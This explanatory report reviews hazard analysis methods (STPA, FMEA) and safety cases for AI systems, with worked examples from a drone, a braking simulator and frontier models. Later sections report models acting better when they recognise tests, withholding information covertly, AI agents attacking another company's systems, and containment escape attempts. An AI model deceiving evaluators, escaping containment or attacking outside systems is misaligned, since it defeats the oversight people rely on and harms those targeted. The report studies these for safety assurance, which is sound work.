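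One objection is that almost anything could count as part of a system, including a company's finances and its regulator. System safety engineers limit this problem by drawing the system's boundary around things that designers can influence. They also define a hazard more narrowly than most safety standards do, as a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For example, an aircraft having too little fuel to fly around a storm is a hazard, but the storm is not, because designers can't influence it.

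### How STPA works

STPA is the hazard analysis that Leveson and John Thomas developed from these ideas. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used it on three AI systems. One was an alarm, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The steps, with examples based on that alarm, are:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that someone involved wants to avoid, such as the death of a baby or damage to a doctor's reputation. One hazard is a model that performs worse than its requirements allow.
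2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Commands, called control actions, go down the diagram and feedback comes back up. A doctor orders tests, for example, and the alarm is part of the feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts consider what would happen if the controller left it out, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it at the wrong time, or applied it for too long or too short a time. A doctor might order a test too late.
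4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. A doctor who doesn't understand what set off the alarm could order the wrong test. The analysts then write a safety requirement to prevent this, such as showing the doctor which measurements caused the alarm.

By drawing the diagram, Rismani and colleagues found a problem that depends on hospital policy. The designers meant the alarm to advise doctors, who make the final decision. But if a hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm, the software is in effect controlling them. A false alarm then matters much more, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

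Many loss scenarios involve a controller with an inaccurate model of the process it controls. Dobbe says that every controller needs a goal that includes safety, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of how the process behaves. He applies this list to a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, using a risk-scoring system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The system had no information about how a false accusation would affect a family, and no safeguards against false accusations. If officials had treated false accusations as a hazard, they would have had to give families a proper way to contest them.

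STPA doesn't produce probabilities. Leveson holds that there may be better ways to understand risk, but an engineer who has to meet a limit such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour will still need other evidence.

### An STPA of a delivery drone

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. Its example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest.

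**Losses and hazards.** They kept the first step of STPA unchanged. The losses were death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. The hazards were that the drone could fly too close to an obstacle, fail to reach its destination, or fail to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. They then wrote constraints for the first hazard. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it came closer, the system had to detect this and prevent a collision.

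The control structure step needed the biggest change. A conventional drone has separate programs for tasks such as planning the route and setting the motor speeds, so an engineer can draw the commands that pass between them. The learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions, so there are no intermediate commands to draw. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They trained the network on the whole mission for 20 million time steps but tested each phase separately.

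**Unsafe control actions.** They treated "avoid the obstacle" as if it were a single command and went through the four ways it could be unsafe:

| Way the command could be unsafe | What the drone does | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | Doesn't avoid an obstacle in its path | Too close to an obstacle |
| Given in the wrong situation | Swerves when there is no obstacle | Fails to recover from the manoeuvre |
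| Wrong time | Starts to turn too late | Too close to an obstacle |
| Wrong duration or strength | Doesn't turn hard enough | Too close to an obstacle |

**Loss scenarios.** An engineer would normally use the control diagram to work out why each of these might happen. Senczyszyn and colleagues used experiments. They placed the drone on one side of a tree and its target on the other, and recorded 20 flights. Then they added wind or more trees. When the drone was at a distance d of less than 0.25 metres from the obstacle, it received a penalty:

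penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

At a distance of 0.10 metres, for example, the penalty is −3. They also recorded how often the drone got past the obstacle:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone's success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most of the failures to the strength of the turn, which is the last row of the first table. In a wind of 9 metres per second, the drone sometimes turned too weakly and sometimes too hard.

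The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of a similar size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. They also added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but haven't yet published the results.

The paper overstates the drone's safety. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which is the first hazard on the paper's own list. The success rate was still 100% because the drone didn't crash. The wind limit is also doubtful. If the drone made 20 flights in wind of 4.5 metres per second, a 95% success rate means one flight failed, and the true failure rate could be above 20%.

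Replacing the control structure with phases of flight also left out much of what Leveson wants engineers to study. A wind limit, for example, works only if someone measures the wind and has the authority to keep the drone on the ground. In a conventional STPA, engineers would put that person in the diagram and consider what happens if the forecast is wrong or the customer is in a hurry.

### Do these methods suit learned software?

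Khlaaf objects to using FMEA and other hardware methods on AI. These methods assume that failures are random, like those of an electronic part damaged by radiation, and engineers can measure how often such parts fail. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and continue until someone changes it. In one of her examples, a calculation error in a self-driving car replaces the speed limit with an invalid value, and the car accelerates out of control. An engineer could measure how often this happens without learning anything about the mistake that causes it. Khlaaf adds that FMEA focuses on individual parts, so it isn't suited to finding problems that arise between them.

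Her objection is strongest against the likelihood scores. A team that has just designed a filter has no failure records for it, so the team has to guess the score. The team can still list failure modes, whether or not the failures are random. For example, Rismani and colleagues used FMEA to find the missing English words, which were a design fault.

STPA avoids both problems because analysts study interactions and don't need failure rates. Khlaaf recommends it for this purpose, but she identifies two limits of safety engineering methods in general when engineers apply them to learned components. First, it is hard to set a tolerable risk for a failure that nobody can quantify. Second, many techniques for checking ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs about the code, don't carry over to learned models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

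The second limit also applies to STPA, as the drone shows. The analysis produced a clear requirement to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. A programmer could write that rule into conventional software and check it, but Senczyszyn and colleagues could only change the rewards, retrain the network and see whether the drone flew better. Dobbe proposes expecting the model to fail and putting safeguards around it. For example, a separate program could stop the drone whenever its distance sensor detects something too close.

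In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues heard about similar difficulties when they interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The practitioners liked having a structured process but thought FMEA left out how people use a system. They liked that STPA starts with the people who could lose something.

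But some doubted they could carry out the steps. One researcher said the functions of a large model are spread through it without clear boundaries, so it would be hard to list them. Another had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA requires. These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. They were interested in trying STPA only if they could see evidence that it worked.

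### A model with no stated conditions of use

The practitioners also worried about systems with no defined application, or with many. Engineers analysing a self-driving car start with its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work safely. If these are motorways in clear weather, they can list hazards such as a lorry that has broken down in the fast lane. A general-purpose model has no such domain. People may ask the same chatbot to write a wedding speech, check a contract or identify a rash, so a mistake could be harmless or fatal, depending on the task. Khlaaf argues that the number of applications makes it impossible to assess the risk of the model as a whole.

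Her remedy is to write an operational design domain for each intended use. It has five categories:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including users and those whose data trained the model
- the place where a problem could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- characteristics protected by equality law, such as race or disability
- the assets at stake, such as data or money

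Assessors go through combinations of factors, such as the application, where a problem arises and the protected characteristic involved, and write down the hazards they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer detector that may miss a cancer because its training images don't properly represent people with darker skin. The application is health, the problem arises in the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The assessors then grade each hazard for severity and frequency, decide how to reduce the risk, and grade the hazard again.

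The first difficulty is the number of combinations. Khlaaf's sample lists have 8 main kinds of people, 6 places where problems can arise, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which give 6,384 combinations (8 × 6 × 19 × 7) for a single application. Most of them won't matter, but the assessors need a way to decide which ones do. Grading hazards by severity and frequency would help, but Khlaaf leaves estimating frequency to future research.

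Her remedy works best for an organisation that controls how people use the model. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes for nurses on its adult wards. Once the hospital has written down this use, its staff can see that a summary might leave out an allergy, and they can display the allergy list from the patient's record next to every summary. They probably wouldn't have thought of that safeguard while assessing a chatbot for every possible use.

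The hospital also has to keep nurses within the stated use. A car can detect heavy rain with its sensors and slow down or stop. But the limits on a language model often concern the purpose of a request, which may not be clear from the words. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a drug could be studying for an exam or about to give an injection.

The model's developer has a harder problem, because it offers the model to the public for almost any purpose. It could publish a list of permitted uses, but someone who wants help with a crime will ignore it. Khlaaf could rightly reply that nobody should certify such a model for all purposes at once, but people are already using these models for purposes nobody has assessed, so someone still has to look for the hazards.

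STPA partly avoids the need to analyse every use of a system, because there are far fewer kinds of loss than uses. Analysts can pick one serious loss and work back to the decisions that could lead to it. They can also choose one activity in which people have some control. When Rismani and colleagues analysed a text-to-image system, they found "use of the demo" too vague as a boundary, so they studied how an artist creates and publishes one storyboard. They chose this activity because the artist chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish the result.

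Neither approach gives a complete list of hazards, and any list can go out of date. Rismani and colleagues found that hazards can arise when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it but the safeguards stay the same. Traditional STPA usually deals with systems whose abilities are fixed, so the researchers added this kind of loss scenario to their version.

### Do they find problems that model evaluations miss?

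The most practical evidence for STPA comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services. Mylius (2025) reports in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. The defects they found led Google to conclude that an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for such a small effort, but Google made the judgement after the incidents, when causes are easier to see. The pilot also didn't test STPA on AI or on physical danger.

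The text-to-image study is useful because Rismani and colleagues used both FMEA and STPA on the same AI system. They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated text-to-image models. Each analysis then took 10 to 12 hours. For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods revealed the problem with new English words, which the researchers believed nobody had reported before. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use them.

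Hazard analysis and model evaluation can work together on a problem like the missing words. Once someone has thought of the problem, a machine learning researcher can type in recent slang and measure how badly the model does. But no test of the finished model would show that late requirements caused a missing filter. Rismani and colleagues call their analysis a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they identified what could go wrong without checking how often it did.

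The drone study is weaker evidence on this question. Senczyszyn and colleagues say their method can reveal problems that standard evaluations might miss, but they didn't compare the two. They could have tested the drone in wind without using STPA. The list of hazards did at least give the researchers a reason to record near misses as well as crashes.

Two studies of the most capable general-purpose models kept the task manageable by each analyzing a single use inside an AI company. In one, Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research. He found possible causes of harm that he thinks a less structured analysis could miss, and he recommends using STPA alongside model evaluations.

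In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered a company that uses AI agents to write its own code. They focused on situations where people could no longer check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against FMEA because it deals with failures of individual parts. They combined STPA with two other methods, one for finding gaps in a company's published plans and one for studying how everyday work can gradually make a system less safe.

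Carlucci and colleagues found that published plans don't always say who is responsible for a safeguard, that a correct decision can come too late, and that safeguards can weaken over time without anything breaking. They say that tests of the model wouldn't reveal these problems. This is convincing, since testing what a model can do doesn't show who is in charge of it. But the analysis doesn't show that any real company has these problems, because it used public documents to study a typical company. They accept that a company may have assigned a responsibility without publishing it, and that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure.

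Researchers could get better evidence by repeating Google's pilot on AI systems without telling the analysts what went wrong. One team would carry out an STPA using only documents from before a set of known incidents, and another would evaluate the model in the usual way. The researchers could then count how many of the incidents each team foresaw, and how many other hazards a company would have had to work through to find those incidents.

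## Can a safety case be made for a learned system?

In many industries, engineers have to do more than list hazards; they have to show in a safety case that they have dealt with them. Some AI companies now say they want to do the same. One team has published a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector, but nobody appears to have published one for a general-purpose model.

### What a safety case contains

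A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a car's automatic brakes are safe enough for motorways. An argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smallest claims. The case also states its assumptions, for example that a mechanic will service the brakes every year. Someone who didn't write the case then reviews it.

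Britain did much to establish the practice. In 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended requiring the operator of every offshore platform to write a safety case, and this became law in 1992. Each operator then had to explain why its own platform was safe, rather than just follow rules written for platforms in general.

Many early safety cases were long reports in which it was hard to tell which evidence supported which claim. In his 1998 thesis, Tim Kelly developed Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw the argument as a diagram. In this notation, "goals" are claims, "strategies" explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, and "solutions" are the evidence at the bottom. The diagram attaches assumptions and context to the goals they affect, so a reviewer can ask what happens if an assumption is wrong. Kelly also described reusable argument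 templates, called patterns.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles published in 2020, centers on a safety case. It lists topics the case must cover but largely lets the company choose the design and tests. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that such standards set requirements "around" the learned parts but don't make clear what evidence would show that a system meets them.

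### From the top claim to the test results

AMLAS is the University of York's method for making a safety case for a learned system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template, which developers fill in as they build the model. If they find a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

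*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The radar detects objects ahead, and a learned detector uses the camera image to decide whether an object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage", which includes a second learned model, rejects images that don't resemble the training data.

They deliberately chose easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case still needed 34 separate items, including documents, data sets and test results. In simplified form, the argument is:

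1. **Top claim.** The detector meets the safety requirements that engineers gave it, in the stated conditions. This assumes that they chose the right requirements.
2. **Hazards.** The car could fail to brake for a pedestrian, or brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. Either could kill someone. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has almost no chance of counteracting ghost braking.
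3. **System requirement.** The car must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.
4. **Model requirements.** When a collision is less than four seconds away, the detector may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres. It may make at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
5. **Data.** The images cover the stated conditions. The human figures used for the final test didn't appear in training.
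6. **Verification.** Engineers who hadn't helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 images. With the safety cage on, it missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres and made about one false detection per 7,000 images within 80 metres.
7. **Deployment.** In simulated drives, the complete system braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios that had one. It didn't brake in any of the 13 scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes.

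The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which braked but was still travelling at about 58 km/h on impact. This doesn't contradict the top claim, because the requirement was to brake, and no detector could have made the car stop in time. But someone who read only the paper's title might expect the car to avoid such collisions.

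Borg and colleagues published both their requirements and their results, so readers can compare them. As written, one requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. The measured figure was 2.3%. In their results section, however, they use a limit of 3% and conclude that the system met every requirement. One of the two limits must be a mistake, and the system meets this requirement only if the correct limit is 3%.

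The safety cage also reduces one hazard while increasing another. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Subtracting the reported counts shows that all 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the only adult man in the test images, a construction worker. The overall miss rate stayed below 7%, so the system still met the requirement. An engineer could catch this problem by adding a separate limit for each kind of pedestrian.

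### The weakest step

The argument is weakest in going from the sixth step to use on a real road. If developers test a model somewhere other than the system it will run on, AMLAS requires them to show that the test conditions are representative enough. The guidance labels this claim G5.6 but doesn't develop it further.

The claim is easy to support for the simulated car, because the same simulator produced the test images. Nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use the system in a real vehicle. For a real car, the argument would depend mostly on G5.6, because a simulator may leave out low sun or a person carrying a mattress.

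The numbers in the requirements are also hard to justify. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want a system to do and what they manage to write down. One requirement for the braking system is that the detector recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. They didn't derive it from a tolerable number of deaths, which under AMLAS should come from the engineers of the whole vehicle.

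The gap is smaller when a hazard is easy to measure. McDermid and Jia examined a learned system that recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard was a sudden, large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The system recommended such a change for 35% of patients, whereas doctors had made one for 2.6%. An engineer can turn this hazard directly into a limit on how much the dose may change in one step, but a requirement to recognise pedestrians is much harder to specify.

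### What would a case for a general-purpose model say?

Two papers in 2024 applied safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The safety case would state its objective, scope, argument and evidence.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, asked what the argument could be. They described four kinds:

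- **Inability**: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control**: the model might be able to, but safeguards around it would prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness**: the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave well.
- **Deference**: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

Inability is the easiest argument to support with tests, but a developer can't keep using it as its models improve. The other three arguments require evidence about safeguards or about how a model will behave, which is harder to get.

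In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), safety engineers at York, including Habli, Hawkins and McDermid, proposed that a safety case should be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects these concerns to the technical argument about the model and the system around it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, so it depends on the context of use and requires more evidence where the risk is greater. These requirements go beyond the 2024 proposals and are difficult to meet for a chatbot that people can use for anything.

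In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety process for training runs. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone other than the author looks for flaws and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

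The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers at York, expects a safety case to cover deployment, so OpenAI's documents would leave out the part that most concerns the public. Still, the Hugging Face attack shows why training and testing need a safety case too.

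By November 2026, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). But no developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a frontier model and had outsiders review it. The closest is a 2025 report in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging people's work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report, which covered only one kind of risk and so was more like one branch of a safety case.

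A company may have good reason to keep parts of a safety case secret, since details of its safeguards could help an attacker. Nuclear operators have the same problem, and their regulators read the confidential parts. OpenAI's reviewers are its own leaders, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. In December 2026, the company proposed that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal left open how to enforce this and what role governments would have. Enforcement matters because an independent review achieves little unless the reviewer can stop the project.

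### What do engineers say is wrong with safety cases?

Some of the strongest criticism of safety cases comes from safety engineers. Nancy Leveson, whose work on system safety led to STPA, warned in 2011 that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, a form of confirmation bias. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

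The standard example of a failed safety case is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case that missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The case also came more than thirty years after the aircraft was designed, when a serious problem would have been expensive to fix.

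Defenders of safety cases reply that both faults are avoidable. Kelly recommended developing the case alongside the design, and AMLAS requires this. The simulated braking system shows why this helps. During development, the team found that the safety cage couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so they switched off that check for objects less than 10 metres away.

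Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long experience of assuring critical systems, address confirmation bias by requiring authors to search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, record each one and explain how they resolved it. OpenAI's written dissent has a similar purpose. It would be more convincing from someone outside the company, because an employee may share the team's assumptions or its wish to finish the project.

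Leveson also complained that papers on safety cases mostly offered opinions or instructions, with little data on whether the cases prevent accidents. This objection is harder to answer. The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can give false confidence, but a single accident isn't enough to tell whether safety cases help on average.

Bloomfield and Rushby turned to AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They support the use of safety cases but have three main worries about how AI developers are approaching them:

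- Developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, so the analysis may cover the model but leave out the people and organisations around it.
- They don't say enough about which risks are tolerable.
- They lack a theory that connects their evidence to the model's future behaviour.

The most serious problem is predicting what a learned model will do in untested situations. Engineers make such predictions for ordinary code by analysing it, but Khlaaf pointed out that many of their techniques don't carry over to learned models. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a critical system needs confidence orders of magnitude higher than an everyday one, and that methods for everyday systems don't scale up to that level.

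OpenAI partly concedes the point, acknowledging that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. A developer could still argue that an incomplete case is better than none, since it shows reviewers where the gaps are. That is a good reason to write one, but calling it a safety case could mislead a regulator, as Khlaaf and Myers West warned.

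In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a big improvement if the company carried them out in full, but still wouldn't add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his concerns is that the documents list risks one by one, which can leave out risks nobody has thought of. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even when a safeguard stops it, for the same reason that safety engineers record near misses.

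### When a model recognises the test

Test results support a claim about real use only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A steel beam does, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

A language model can learn to behave better when it recognises a test, without anyone programming it to. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported evidence of this in September 2025. They had trained two models to stop taking "covert actions", such as withholding relevant information from a user, and measured how often the models still did so:

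| Model | Before the training | After the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement may disappear in real use. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks and rarer when they added some.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and r₂ its rate in the rest:

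measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose the measured rate is 0.4% and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its rate in the other 20% is 0.4% / 0.2 = 2%. If it recognises 98%, its rate in the other 2% is 0.4% / 0.02 = 20%. These shares are invented, but they show that running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% more precise and still leave r₂ unknown.

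The problem has since affected a developer's evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo, which was testing it, did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express. This is sensible, but a low rate could mean either that the model rarely recognises tests or that it rarely mentions doing so.

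### What could support the tests?

One answer is to measure behaviour in real use, which is how Volkswagen was exposed. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. This evidence doesn't depend on a realistic test, but it arrives only once the model is able to do harm. A developer can reduce the danger by giving a new model to a few users first and limiting what it can do.

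Monitoring also works best when a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. OpenAI measures how well the reasoning does this and recommends hiding it from automated graders during training, so that the model isn't rewarded for how its reasoning looks. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI also finds more capable models harder to monitor. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs new evidence for each model.

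Researchers can also look inside the model. In 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This method can improve the estimate of r₂, but researchers cannot be sure they have found every relevant signal.

The most promising alternative is what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, because it doesn't assume that the model will behave well. The developer tests the barriers around the model by having people and other models attack them. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside its training systems, which are supposed to have no live connection. A failed attack is weaker evidence if the attacking model performed below its ability, so human attackers still matter. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to conclude that it shouldn't rely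 on this kind of containment alone.

For now, a developer could make a reasonable safety case for a limited use, such as a model that summarises documents and has no internet access. A reviewer can inspect barriers such as this, and the case still holds if the model behaves differently outside a test. A safety case is much harder to make for an agent that needs wide access to do its job, because the developer has to remove some of the barriers and rely more on the model's behaviour.

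## What do machine learning researchers add to a safety-critical design?

The weakest step in a safety case for a learned component is the inference from test results to real use. Machine learning researchers know a good deal about why models that do well in testing later go wrong, and they have tools that can strengthen this step. Most of these tools are for models inside physical machines.

A factory might use a robot arm to stack boxes, with a camera system that has to stop the arm whenever a person comes within reach. A safety engineer can work out how quickly the arm must stop and what should happen if the camera loses power. A machine learning researcher is needed to explain why a working camera, running software with no bugs, might fail to detect someone in plain view.

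### How a model can pass its tests and still fail

Safety engineers are used to looking for broken parts and coding mistakes. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a learned model has no written rules or separate modules to inspect, and that a short patch cannot make it error-free.

One cause of failure is an accidental correlation in the training data. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Training lowers the average penalty, so a model may learn any pattern that helps to lower it. Suppose 95% of the bear photographs contain snow and 95% of the dog photographs don't. A model that labels snowy pictures as bears and the rest as dogs will be right 95% of the time without using the animal. Test photographs from the same collection have the same correlation,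 so the test won't reveal the problem. In the factory, if everyone in the training images wears an orange vest, the system may learn to detect vests and miss a visitor in a grey coat.

Failures under distribution shift have a related cause. Training fits a model to the conditions in its data and does little to constrain its behavior elsewhere. The committee shows a robot whose success at grasping objects fell drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper. A shift can worsen performance even if the training data included every situation, because training allows more errors in rare cases to reduce errors in common ones. If a machine in the factory starts jamming every day instead of once a month, a rare case becomes common and the model's error rate rises.

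An attacker can also alter an input. Training uses a calculation that shows how to adjust the model's parameters to lower the penalty, and the attacker uses the same calculation to adjust the image so that the penalty goes up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results to get a score. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who picks the direction for each pixel can move the score by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why an engineer who tests a camera with random noise can miss the weakness. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects, so an attacker doesn't need access to the image file. When the committee wrote its report, the best models on a standard benchmark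 of such attacks were right only about 70% of the time.

Finally, the camera may record something that was missing from the training photographs, or a familiar object in an unfamiliar role. Hendrycks and colleagues list stop signs that a driver should ignore, including one printed on a shirt and one a traffic officer is holding upside down.

The obvious defence is a novelty detector, which compares the model's internal representation of a new image with those of the training images and raises an alarm if they are far apart. However, it can miss new kinds of image because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, illustrates this with a network trained to recognise six classes of small photograph. The network represented each image as 384 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Training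 had moved the six known classes away from the centre. When the researchers gave the network images from four new classes, most stayed near the centre, where a detector could find them. Others landed among the known classes, and a detector that used the same coordinates couldn't tell them apart.

### Changing the V-model

The National Academies committee would keep the V-model but change the work at each stage. It doesn't divide that work between the two professions, though their skills suggest a way to do so.

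Safety engineers would first divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, including attacks. This is close to the hazard analysis they already do. They would need help from the factory's workers, who know, for example, that boxes jam and that someone then kneels beside the arm to free them. The committee wants the catalogue to be exhaustive, which is more realistic for a factory robot than for a car.

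The catalogue matters because it gives each scenario its own error rate. Suppose the team tests the camera system on 100,000 images that contain a person:

| Scenario | Images | People missed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking or standing in the open | 98,000 | 98 | 0.1% |
| Partly hidden by a pallet | 1,800 | 36 | 2% |
| Kneeling to free a jammed box | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All images | 100,000 | 194 | 0.19% |

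The system is 99.8% accurate overall, but it misses almost a third of kneeling workers, who are closest to the arm and least able to jump clear. Further training could make this worse while improving the overall accuracy. If the miss rate fell to 0.05% for people in the open but rose to 45% for kneeling workers, total misses would drop from 194 to 175.

The next step is to write data requirements, since a learned component has no functional specification. The two professions have to do this together. The engineers can list what varies in the factory, such as lighting, clothing and posture. The machine learning researchers then decide how many images of each combination to collect and how consistently people have to label them.

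The researchers estimate how much data the team needs by collecting a small sample and plotting a learning curve, which shows how the error rate falls as the number of training images grows. Suppose 200 images of kneeling workers give a miss rate of 30% and 800 give 15%. If the miss rate keeps halving each time the number of images quadruples, the team will need 1,800 images to reach 10%, 180,000 to reach 1% and 18 million to reach 0.1%.

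The engineers can use this curve to decide where to spend money. Suppose they accept a 10% miss rate from the camera and add a pressure mat that fails to detect a person once in 1,000 times. Because the mat doesn't depend on the image, the chance that both miss the same person is 1 in 10,000. Together they miss people a hundredth as often as a camera with a 1% miss rate, and they need a hundredth of the images. A researcher working only on the model wouldn't think of adding the mat, but the engineers need the curve to know how many more images it would take to remove the last few percentage points of error.

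Each learned component also needs a novelty detector. Machine learning researchers would build it, and engineers would decide what the robot does when it detects something new. The committee points out that collecting data for the detector is paradoxical, because once a team has pictures of a new object, it will usually want to train the main model on them, and then the object is no longer new. The committee suggests varying known objects in ways that might occur, such as changing their size, colour or speed.

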